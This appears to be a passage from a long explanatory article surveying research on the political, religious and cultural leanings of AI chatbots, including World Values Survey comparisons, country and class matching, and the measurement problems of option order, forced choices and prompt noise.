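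On this measure, where 100% would mean fully consistent treatment, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, GPT-5.5 38.0% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. The scores measure how much the two replies in a pair differ in their treatment, but not which side was treated better, so on their own they are not evidence of a left lean. Phan and colleagues also score helpfulness, because a model could be perfectly consistent by being equally evasive about everything.

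The two studies tested mostly different models, but that can hardly explain a drop from over 90% to under 50%. Anthropic points out that fewer models will pass when a test covers more aspects of a reply. A company's claim that its chatbot is "even-handed" therefore means little unless readers know which aspects the test covered.

### Religion

Religion was the subject on which OpenAI's liberal models gave conservative answers in 2023, and newer evidence on religion doesn't fit a left-right scale either. Scholars from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities tested 14 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, partly on the advice they give people who are thinking of changing their religion. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* reports that the models encouraged a move to agnosticism 70% of the time, to the Baha'i faith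 63% and to Catholicism 61%. They encouraged a move to evangelical Protestantism 33% of the time, to Sunni Islam 32% and to Jehovah's Witnesses 3.1%.

Evangelicals and Sunni Muslims ended up side by side, which would be unlikely if the models were simply favoring Democrats' religious preferences. Grok tended to favor Catholic and Protestant traditions, while Claude models were among the least biased.

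The consortium also found that models rarely mentioned religious views when answering ethical questions, an omission that a multiple-choice survey would miss. It collected hundreds of these questions, about matters such as grief, love and loss, from real ChatGPT conversations and from members of faith communities. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, many people expected an AI to acknowledge religious views on such questions. A churchgoer could find nothing to disagree with in a reply and still notice that it omits what matters most to her.

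### When an accurate answer favors one side

Some people object that part of what these tests record as a left lean is just accuracy. The LessWrong essay gives climate change, vaccines and tariffs as examples. On each, a model that reports the expert consensus will sound liberal to many Americans. The Decoder raises the same objection to Schaul's test, and adds that to give a conservative answer, a chatbot would sometimes have to treat facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

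Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think this explains their own result, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and because Democrats and independents saw the slant, as Republicans did. The second reason is weaker. A Democrat can recognize that a reply helps her party and still think it is entirely true, in which case she would not call it biased.

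The first point is stronger, because accuracy cannot account for a lean on questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty. There are facts about whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people, but nobody can get from those facts to "abolish it" without deciding how much weight to give to retribution, mercy and the risk of a mistake. Harrison quotes a reply from one of Alibaba's models that included the moral claim that abolition "shows that human life is always valuable" but did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Schaul found that GPT-5.5's answers also argued against the death penalty, and that they endorsed abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy.

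Many questions involve both evidence and values. Economists have evidence about what tariffs do to prices, but whether higher prices are worth paying to protect an industry is a value judgment. The sensible course is to be firm about the evidence and leave the judgment to the user. Under Anthropic's similar guidelines, Claude should be accurate on every topic and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But the parties also disagree about where a consensus exists. A reply made up of accurate statements can also be slanted if the model selects them from one side, and OpenAI's test counts this as a fault.

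The parties' positions also change. The LessWrong essay points out that most Republicans used to proudly cite the evidence against tariffs. A model whose answer about tariffs stayed the same would have moved left on any scale whose ends are the parties' positions at the time.

Schaul reports that President Trump's July 2025 executive order requires chatbots to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. The obvious definitions of neutrality conflict. Most Americans support the death penalty, so a chatbot that followed public opinion would support it too, while one that kept an equal distance from the parties would take no side. A chatbot that gives both sides of everything will sometimes offer an argument like Gemini's for conquering territory, which no other chatbot in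 Schaul's test made.

Whether a model counts as left-wing depends on which country's parties it is compared with. Support for public healthcare puts a chatbot on the left in the United States, but it is an ordinary position for conservatives in much of Europe. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) draws on about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Most of the models usually landed near the middle of the Swedish parties. The exception was Grok, which deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

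Which parties the models resemble also depends on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models' answers to two sets of Swiss political questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire about general political positions, the models' answers were closest to those of the Social Democrats and the Greens. On concrete proposals from Swiss referendums, they were closest to the positions of the centrist party Die Mitte and the center-right FDP. The paper suggests that models may favor progressive principles but not always the policies that follow from them when a question includes the drawbacks and counterarguments.

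## Which countries the models resemble

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so comparisons with Democrats and Republicans leave out most of humanity. Three widely cited studies from 2023 and 2024 compared models with national samples from dozens of countries. Their exact scores are for models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. Newer tests have mostly confirmed the broad pattern but made it harder to say which country, if any, the models resemble.

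### Treating a model as another country

Atari and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, to the World Values Survey as if it were one more country. The human data came from 94,278 people in 65 nations, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. The researchers asked GPT each question 1,000 times and had 262 questions left after cleaning the data.

The first analysis grouped countries by the similarity of their answers and placed GPT beside the United States and Uruguay. The next closest were Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the farthest away.

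For the main test, the researchers correlated people's average answers in each country with GPT's across all the questions. They then compared these correlations with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's (r = −0.70). The resemblance was even more strongly correlated with income per person (r = 0.85) and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85), which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

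Two further tasks did not involve opinions. In one, GPT chose the two most closely related words from sets of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair words by category, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people tend to do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles. This second task tests GPT's picture of the average person, and that picture is inaccurate because most people are not WEIRD.

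GPT's answers were not especially close to any country's, so saying that GPT answers like an American is too strong. Atari and colleagues used a statistical method to find the main dimensions along which countries' answers differ. GPT was near the rich Western countries on the two most important dimensions, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier compared with all the human populations.

Durmus and colleagues found much the same with different questions and a different model. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions, mostly from Pew's international surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey. The one Anthropic model they tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Its answers could still differ greatly from those of people in all these countries. When asked to choose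 between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

The third study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), placed models on the cultural map. The final version, from 2024, covers 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. Each model answered the ten questions behind the map in the role of an "average human being" or a similarly worded persona. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, compared with 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied more between traditional and secular values, with no trend over time.

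### Answering for a named country

Durmus and Tao both tested whether models could be steered by asking them to answer as someone from a particular country. In Tao and colleagues' study, this reduced the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries on the map from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell much more for some countries, such as Jordan, where it went from 4.10 to 0.36.

For 29% of countries and territories, prompting GPT-4o to answer as someone from that place didn't improve the match or made it worse. Finland was the closest match without the prompt, at a distance of 0.20, but the distance grew to 2.43 when GPT-4o answered as a Finn. The distance grew similarly for Switzerland and Luxembourg, and it rose from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

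Country prompts can also replace a Western default with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of both Americans and Russians choose that answer. When the researchers asked how a Russian would respond, that probability rose to 73.9%, and "morally acceptable" got only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians choose it. The model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity to explain its choice.

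Across the whole dataset, naming Russia or China in the prompt still made the answers more similar to that country's than to any other's, but translating the questions did not have this effect. When Durmus and colleagues asked in Russian, the answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. They found the same pattern with Chinese and Turkish translations.

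Newer work suggests that country prompts still help, but more for some countries than others. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extends Tao's method to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Country prompts helped those models too, and searching automatically for better prompts improved the results further on average, but the results for some countries were still poor. Early results from Atari's laboratory also vary by country. He told MacAndrew, in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), that models describe the moral values of the United States, Belgium or Germany mostly correctly, but get Egypt's and Turkey's wrong in systematic ways.

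### Newer models on the cultural map

Atari also told MacAndrew that the results barely changed when his team repeated the "Which Humans?" analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. *The Economist* did a much larger update in June 2026, when it put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models and placed the models on the two axes of the cultural map.

Most of the models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner with the Western liberal democracies. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), they were generally more secular and self-expressive than the countries in that corner. Grok was the exception, scoring high on self-expression but giving much more traditional answers, including on religion.

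Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found the same lean in twelve mostly small models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all landed in its self-expressive half. Their exact positions are less reliable, because changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by up to 2.4 units.

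Part of the reason models end up beyond every human population on the map could be that a country's position is an average of people who disagree, while a model that answers consistently is more comparable to one person. One of the map's ten questions asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If 70% of a country's people answer 10 and the other 30% answer 1, the country's average is 7.3. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 10, well above that average, even though 70% of the country's people give the same answer. A model can therefore be more liberal than the Swedish average and still resemble a great many Swedes.

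A model unlike any country on the map may still resemble some people. National averages on ten questions cannot distinguish a model whose values are unlike anyone's from one that answers like a typical liberal graduate.

### Models built in China

If models reflected the culture of the companies that make them, Chinese models would answer more like Chinese people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about values such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. They also answered 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment are justifiable.

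Haslett and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of each of several thousand Chinese and American participants. Their measure is essentially a correlation, so it depends on which items a respondent rates higher than others and is unaffected by a general tendency to give high ratings. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

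A few topics accounted for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models, if anything, gave slightly more accepting answers about homosexuality than the American ones.

The evidence from the moral questionnaire is less clear. The Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's, so some of the models' apparent American lean on that questionnaire may come from how varied the Chinese answers were. That variation cannot explain all of the lean, because it was substantially larger in all 20 models than in the Chinese average.

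Haslett and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that reached a different conclusion. It found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. But its only human participants were 30 Chinese university students, so it could not show which country's people the models resembled.

Questions about personal morality also leave out the subjects the Chinese government insists on most. Why Evolution Is True reports that DeepSeek's model strongly disagreed with calling Taiwan an independent country. When *The Economist* compared the models with American voters, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative one. A Chinese model can give American-sounding answers about divorce but follow Beijing's line on Taiwan, and an average over many questions would hide the difference.

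The maker's nationality was a poor guide to a model's position on *The Economist*'s cultural map. Tunguz (2026) points out in *AI Worldviews* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place. So were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, the two models furthest towards self-expression. But two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis.

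A model's answers may depend more on the language of the question than on who made the model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* also reports that models assess political figures differently in different languages. For example, prompts in Arabic produced relatively favorable assessments of free-market advocates.

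This is compatible with Durmus's and Haslett's finding that translating a question does not bring a model's answers much closer to those of the people who speak the language, because the answers can still change a good deal. Someone in Beijing who asks in Chinese may well get a different answer from someone in Boston, but still not a typically Chinese one.

### Advice to users in ten countries

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether they should get divorced than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, therefore tested the advice that models give. He wrote ten dilemmas on subjects such as arranged marriage, a woman's career after her wedding, and whether to challenge a manager, each ending with "What should I do?" He put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if from users in ten countries.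 Some of these users wrote in English and others in their own language, and some stated where they were from. This produced 840 replies.

Two other AI models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the score of the user's country on a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to the same range. A positive result means the advice was more individualist than the country's people.

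| Replies | Average gap from the country's score |
|---|---|
| All 840 | +0.76 |
| Users in Nigeria | +1.85 |
| Users in India | +0.82 |
| Users in Germany | +0.68 |
| Users in Japan | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 |

The gap was widest on women's careers and on marriage. On challenging a manager, all three models advised more deference than one would expect from the survey, so the gap was slightly negative (−0.26). A general label such as "individualist" thus describes only part of the models' behavior.

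The scoring is weak, however. The two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation, and no human raters checked them. The subtraction is a bigger problem, because it makes sense only if a reply's rating and a country's average survey answer are in the same units. The rating is an AI model's judgment of a piece of advice, while the survey answer might be a population's view of divorce. It isn't clear what a reply about an arranged marriage would have to contain to match a national score of 2.1.

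Jeripity Venkata may also have used the wrong survey question for both marriage dilemmas. He lists the divorce question as number 45, while Haslett and colleagues list it as number 185 in the same wave of the survey. This could be a slip in the write-up, but if the country scores came from the wrong question, the gaps on marriage would mean very little.

Japan's high country score could explain its gap. Japan scores 4.07, the highest of the ten countries, compared with 3.52 for the United States and 1.94 for Nigeria. A model that gave the same advice everywhere, rated 3.6, would have a gap of about −0.5 for Japan and +1.7 for Nigeria, close to the figures in the table. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models apply an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society, but no stereotype is needed to produce these gaps. The scores explain India's gap less well. India's score of 2.08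 is nearly as low as Nigeria's, but its gap is less than half as large, which suggests that the models do adapt their advice to Indian users.

Comparisons between replies to the same dilemma are more reliable because they do not depend on the survey. When the user's country was stated, Claude's advice was about 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. These effects are small and go in opposite directions, which is another reason to doubt that writing in one's own language reliably brings advice closer to local values.

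The audit is decent evidence that the individualist lean in models' survey answers carries over into their advice about family life, since it found a lean in the same direction as the larger survey studies did. However, its figure of +0.76 is not a dependable measure of the lean's size. A gap between a model's advice and the prevailing views in a user's country is also not necessarily a mistake. For example, a Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether to keep her job after her wedding may be asking because she disagrees with people around her.

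### Where the label WEIRD fits badly

The usual summary of these findings is that models are WEIRD. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues examined which parts of that label account for the resemblance. They gave 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct, another older model, and measured how closely its answers matched those of 64 countries and territories. They then scored each place on every letter of WEIRD, using, for example, average years of schooling for "educated" and national income per person for "rich".

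Each of the five WEIRD characteristics, taken alone, was associated with a closer match by default. But rich countries also tend to be educated and industrialized, so Qi and colleagues put all five into one statistical model to separate their effects. Only "rich" and "Western" still predicted a closer match, and "rich" was the stronger predictor. With 64 places and five overlapping characteristics, the exact ranking is uncertain, but it fits Atari and colleagues' finding that a country's income predicted its resemblance to GPT better than its cultural distance from the United States did. Qi and colleagues also note that Henrich, who helped coin the term "WEIRD", has argued against taking it apart letter by letter because he meant it to raise awareness.

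Uruguay is a stable democracy with a high income by Latin American standards, and it is unusually secular for the region, but lists of Western countries often leave it out. In Atari and colleagues' analysis, it was one of GPT's two closest matches. On Tao and colleagues' map, however, it was about 1.57 units from GPT-4o, much farther than Finland or the Netherlands. The two studies used different models and different questions. Atari's comparison covers 262 items on subjects ranging from migration to trust, while Tao's covers ten. Uruguay may be close to the models on many subjects that the map doesn't cover.

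Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Instruct represented East Asian populations and Russia relatively well when it answered as people from those places. A simple division between the West and the rest is therefore misleading. Japan, for example, is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, so it has every WEIRD trait except being Western. A researcher who uses Japan or South Korea as the "non-Western" comparison will probably underestimate how badly models match poorer countries. However, Taiwan's results in Tao's study show that models don't always match East Asian populations well.

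The country a model most resembles can change from one question to the next. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, tested PaLM, an older Google model, on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbors. Its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from those of the Netherlands. Overall country rankings are based on averages of results like this one.

### A country or a class of people

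National averages hide differences within a country. Among the American groups in the OpinionQA study, OpenAI's two newest models at the time came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, and such people live in every country. The models might resemble a class of people, and match some countries better only because those countries have more people of that class.

*The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) describes a small Canadian study in which the company Transformer Lab compared five models with Canadians and Americans on the ten survey questions where the two publics differ most. Overall, the models were closer to Canadians, especially on immigration, national pride and confidence in government. They were closer to Americans on the importance of religion and on whether most people can be trusted. Study co-author Ali Asaria suggested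 that the models may reflect wealthy, highly educated Westerners in general, who are more typical of Canada than of the United States. The study did not test this explanation, and ten questions chosen because the two publics differ on them are a narrow basis for calling a model Canadian.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on how close their answers were to a model's. They could then compare the scores of people who differed in country, income, education, religion and other characteristics.

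People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs had higher match scores, and those with doctorates scored noticeably higher than even those with master's degrees. Less religious people also scored higher. But the gap between the best- and worst-matched countries was larger than the gap between groups on any single social characteristic.

| Groups compared | Difference in average score |
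|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household's income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The first group in each row is the one that the models matched better. To test whether Sweden scores higher because it has more graduates and fewer poor or devout people, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to give it roughly the same social makeup as the whole survey. The differences between countries hardly shrank; for Claude Opus 4.6, the typical spread of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. The social characteristics that the survey records therefore explain little of the differences between countries.

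Country and class were about equally informative. A person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%. Most of the variation was therefore between people of the same country and similar social position, so neither nationality nor class describes very well whom a model resembles.

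The balance between country and social characteristics also depended partly on which questions the researchers asked. Wightman and colleagues separately analyzed 21 questions on personal values, in which respondents rate how much a described person is like them. On these, country explained much less than social characteristics did for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and for two of the three Mistral models. The wider set of questions includes concrete issues such as gender equality and same-sex couples, where national politics and media probably have more influence.

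Educated city dwellers in poorer countries are the hardest group to place, because their class should bring them closer to the models while their country should move them further away. Social patterns were much the same across European countries, so an educated, well-off Bulgarian should match the models better than a poorer Bulgarian with little schooling. A comfortable income alone would probably not make her match them as well as a typical Swede does, since the income gap in the table is less than half the country gap. Living in a city seems to add little, as the models matched people in the suburbs better than those in big cities, and people on farms or in the countryside best.

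These results all come from Europe and Israel, where even the poorer countries are rich by world standards. A doctor in Lagos probably has views closer to the models' answers than most Nigerians do, but these results cannot show how much her education would narrow the gap between Nigerians and the models.

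## Whether a model has stable opinions to compare

All the match scores and map positions so far depend on the assumption that a model's survey answers indicate how it would respond in other settings. Several groups of researchers doubt this. If a model picks "agree" because that option came first, or because the prompt did not allow a neutral reply, its answer depends more on the form of the question than on the subject, and any resemblance to the opinions of Democrats or Swedes could be accidental.

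A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it claims to. If a model gives the same survey answer a hundred times, the measurement is reliable, but it may not be valid, because the answer may have no connection with the advice the model gives users. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) tests whether a model keeps the same stance when researchers paraphrase a question, translate it, replace its answer options with an open-ended task, or ask a similar question on the same topic. The open-ended task also bears on validity, since people rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from when they ask about a topic such as abortion.

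### The order and letters of the options

The near-even answers in the census experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues were averages over different orders of the options. Before the averaging, the answers depended heavily on which option had which letter. The researchers call one such effect A-bias. They shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and calculated how much probability a model gave to A beyond its fair share:

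A-bias = average probability of A − 1 / number of options

If a model gives option A a probability of 80% on two-option questions, whatever A stands for, its A-bias is 0.30. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in the small ones. Training on instructions or feedback made little difference to it.

A-bias, the tendency to choose the answer labeled A, can reverse a conclusion about whom a model represents. On the census question about sex, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending only on which answer was listed first.

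Averaging a model's answers over every order of the options removes the bias toward certain positions, but the result may reflect little opinion. Suppose a model always picks A on a yes-or-no question. "Yes" is option A in half of the orderings, so the average is 50% yes and 50% no. This looks like a divided public, although the meaning of the answers had no effect. The models with only pretraining had almost perfectly even averages on every census question. Further training made the answers vary more from question to question, but did not consistently bring them closer to the census.

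This gives a simple explanation for some of the OpinionQA results. Models with only pretraining best matched moderates and people on low incomes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the most evenly divided in their categories. All the models poorly matched people aged 65 or over and widowed people, whose answers were the least evenly divided in their categories. Older people may therefore have scored low because they agree with one another more than younger people do, rather than because their views were missing from the training data.

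The researchers suggest that the shift towards liberals after feedback training could also be an artifact, though the case for this is weaker. They may well be right about the 2023 scores, but American readers also saw a left lean in full replies, which have no option letters to distort the results.

### Forced choices and free replies

Shuffling the options doesn't change the task. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the task changes too. The Political Compass has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. The researchers found 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

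When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, four of their ten models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95% and gave arguments for both sides in 63%. Some models did answer when the prompt pressed them to choose. The most extreme prompt told the model to choose "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-3.5 usually complied with such prompts, while GPT-4 almost never did.

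The researchers tested the effect of wording on the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis (further left) and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis (more libertarian). Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14.

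Röttger and colleagues point out that such shifts exceed the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. But the shifts were only about three points on axes that run from −10 to 10, so the comparison reflects how close together the test placed Biden and Trump as much as how far the models moved. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every paraphrase.

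Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post giving the model's opinion of a statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the free text. The opposite change did not occur on any statement. The difference looks partly like a tendency to choose "agree" in multiple-choice questions, which survey researchers also see in people. But it affected the political result, because about two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right. The free-text answers were still constrained, because the prompt told the model to take a clear stance.

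A missing neutral option can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) later asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, two countries at a time. With four options and no midpoint, the model favored some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. When the researchers added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons.

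The two formats measure different behavior, and it is a mistake to describe the result of either one as the model's values in general. Adding the fifth option did not necessarily reveal what GPT-4o "really" values, because a model may choose the neutral answer if its training rewarded caution. A lean that appears only when the model has to pick a side could still matter if a company uses the model to rank job applicants and it has to put someone first.

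### Small changes in tests of culture

The models in the Political Compass study were old or small. Khan and colleagues ran their other tests on five large models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the answer scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. They compared the resulting shifts in the models' answers with the differences between people in 15 countries.

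On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries (roughly the typical distance from the average) was 0.114. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Countries' average answers are close together, and one step on a four-option question is already 0.33, so a model only has to move one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions to shift by as much as the typical country differs from the average. Even so, these shifts are a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country a model is closest to.

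The researchers also looked for cultural preferences in a realistic task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which version they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preferences significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Individualism was not one of them, but the preference on that dimension changed when the model rated the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as interchangeable, which is debatable because an applicant and an employer can reasonably want different things from a cover letter.

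The researchers also tested whether results on a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They grouped countries by one or two dimensions and checked whether the same groups appeared when they used all six. The agreement was little better than chance, in the human data as well as in the models' answers. This is therefore a reason for caution about short questionnaires, including the cultural map's, more than about models.

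Khan and colleagues write that their work does not show that cultural tests of models are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance, as many psychologists now do, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the problem in August 2026. They gave the ten questions behind the cultural map to 12 models and placed the models among 88 countries with complete data. Each model answered every question under 30 different instructions, while the wording of the question stayed the same. The instructions combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard instructions only asked for a response, the friendly ones included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine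 perspective", and the combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively".

For each model and question, the researchers calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

Seed noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt ten times. Prompt noise is the standard deviation of its answers across the 30 instructions. The spread between models is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. If the ratio of noise to spread is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

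When Mistral-7B, a small French model, rated how important God is in the respondent's life from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 with the prompt held constant and 3.74 across different instructions. The sum of these is 3.16 times the spread between models, which was 1.90, so a single answer from Mistral-7B is almost no evidence of how religious its answers are compared with other models'. Adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice. If they are independent, it is more usual to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers the ratio to 2.30, still far too high to compare models by single answers.

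The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that the researchers could score. It varied greatly between models.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

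Larger models are not always more reliable. GPT-4o was less reliable than its smaller version, possibly because it words its answers in more varied ways, which the researchers' software may have misread. A reliable model can also produce results that don't make sense. The most reliable one, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B, gave such secular answers that its position was above the top edge of the researchers' chart.

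Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B 2.41 units on the map, the largest such shift and slightly more than the 2.39 units between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the standard tone. A researcher who used a friendly prompt for one model and a neutral prompt for another could thus report a cultural difference that came mostly from the prompts. Rewording a survey question to ask about "the role of God" also raised the median ratio for that question from 0.95 to 1.45.

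The ratio's weakness is that its "signal" is only the spread between models. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of the other 29 instructions than it gave under the first. Its prompt noise was 1.23 and its recorded seed noise was 0, so with a spread between models of 2.16 its ratio was an acceptable 0.57. If the spread had been 0.5, the same answers from Claude would have had a ratio of 2.46. The ratio therefore shows whether a question can distinguish between models. Finding out whether a model is closer to Sweden than to Jordan would require comparing the noise with the differences between countries.

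The choice of models also limits the result. Nine of the 12 were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three accessed through OpenAI and Anthropic. The 0.46 is probably too low, because the researchers could not vary Claude's random seed and so recorded no seed noise for it. All the questions were in English, even for models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers.

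Despite this noise, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map still leaned towards self-expression in the standard tone. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved them further in the self-expressive and secular direction. Of the other two models, one declined to answer on homosexuality and abortion, and the other declined to answer on national pride. These are among the questions that best separate countries, so the map will probably work for fewer models as companies train them to avoid such disputes.

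### Whether the models match any group

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* that models neither represent the public nor favor particular social groups. They found that a model's answers on any one topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. They call this pattern "machine bias".

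The evidence comes from four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The models answered as members of up to 687 demographic groups, defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. On happiness, the typical distance between two groups' answers was 0.115 in the survey but only 0.033 for one model, Mixtral. Changing the described person from a young employed Mexican to an elderly German widow changed the model's answers much less than it should have.

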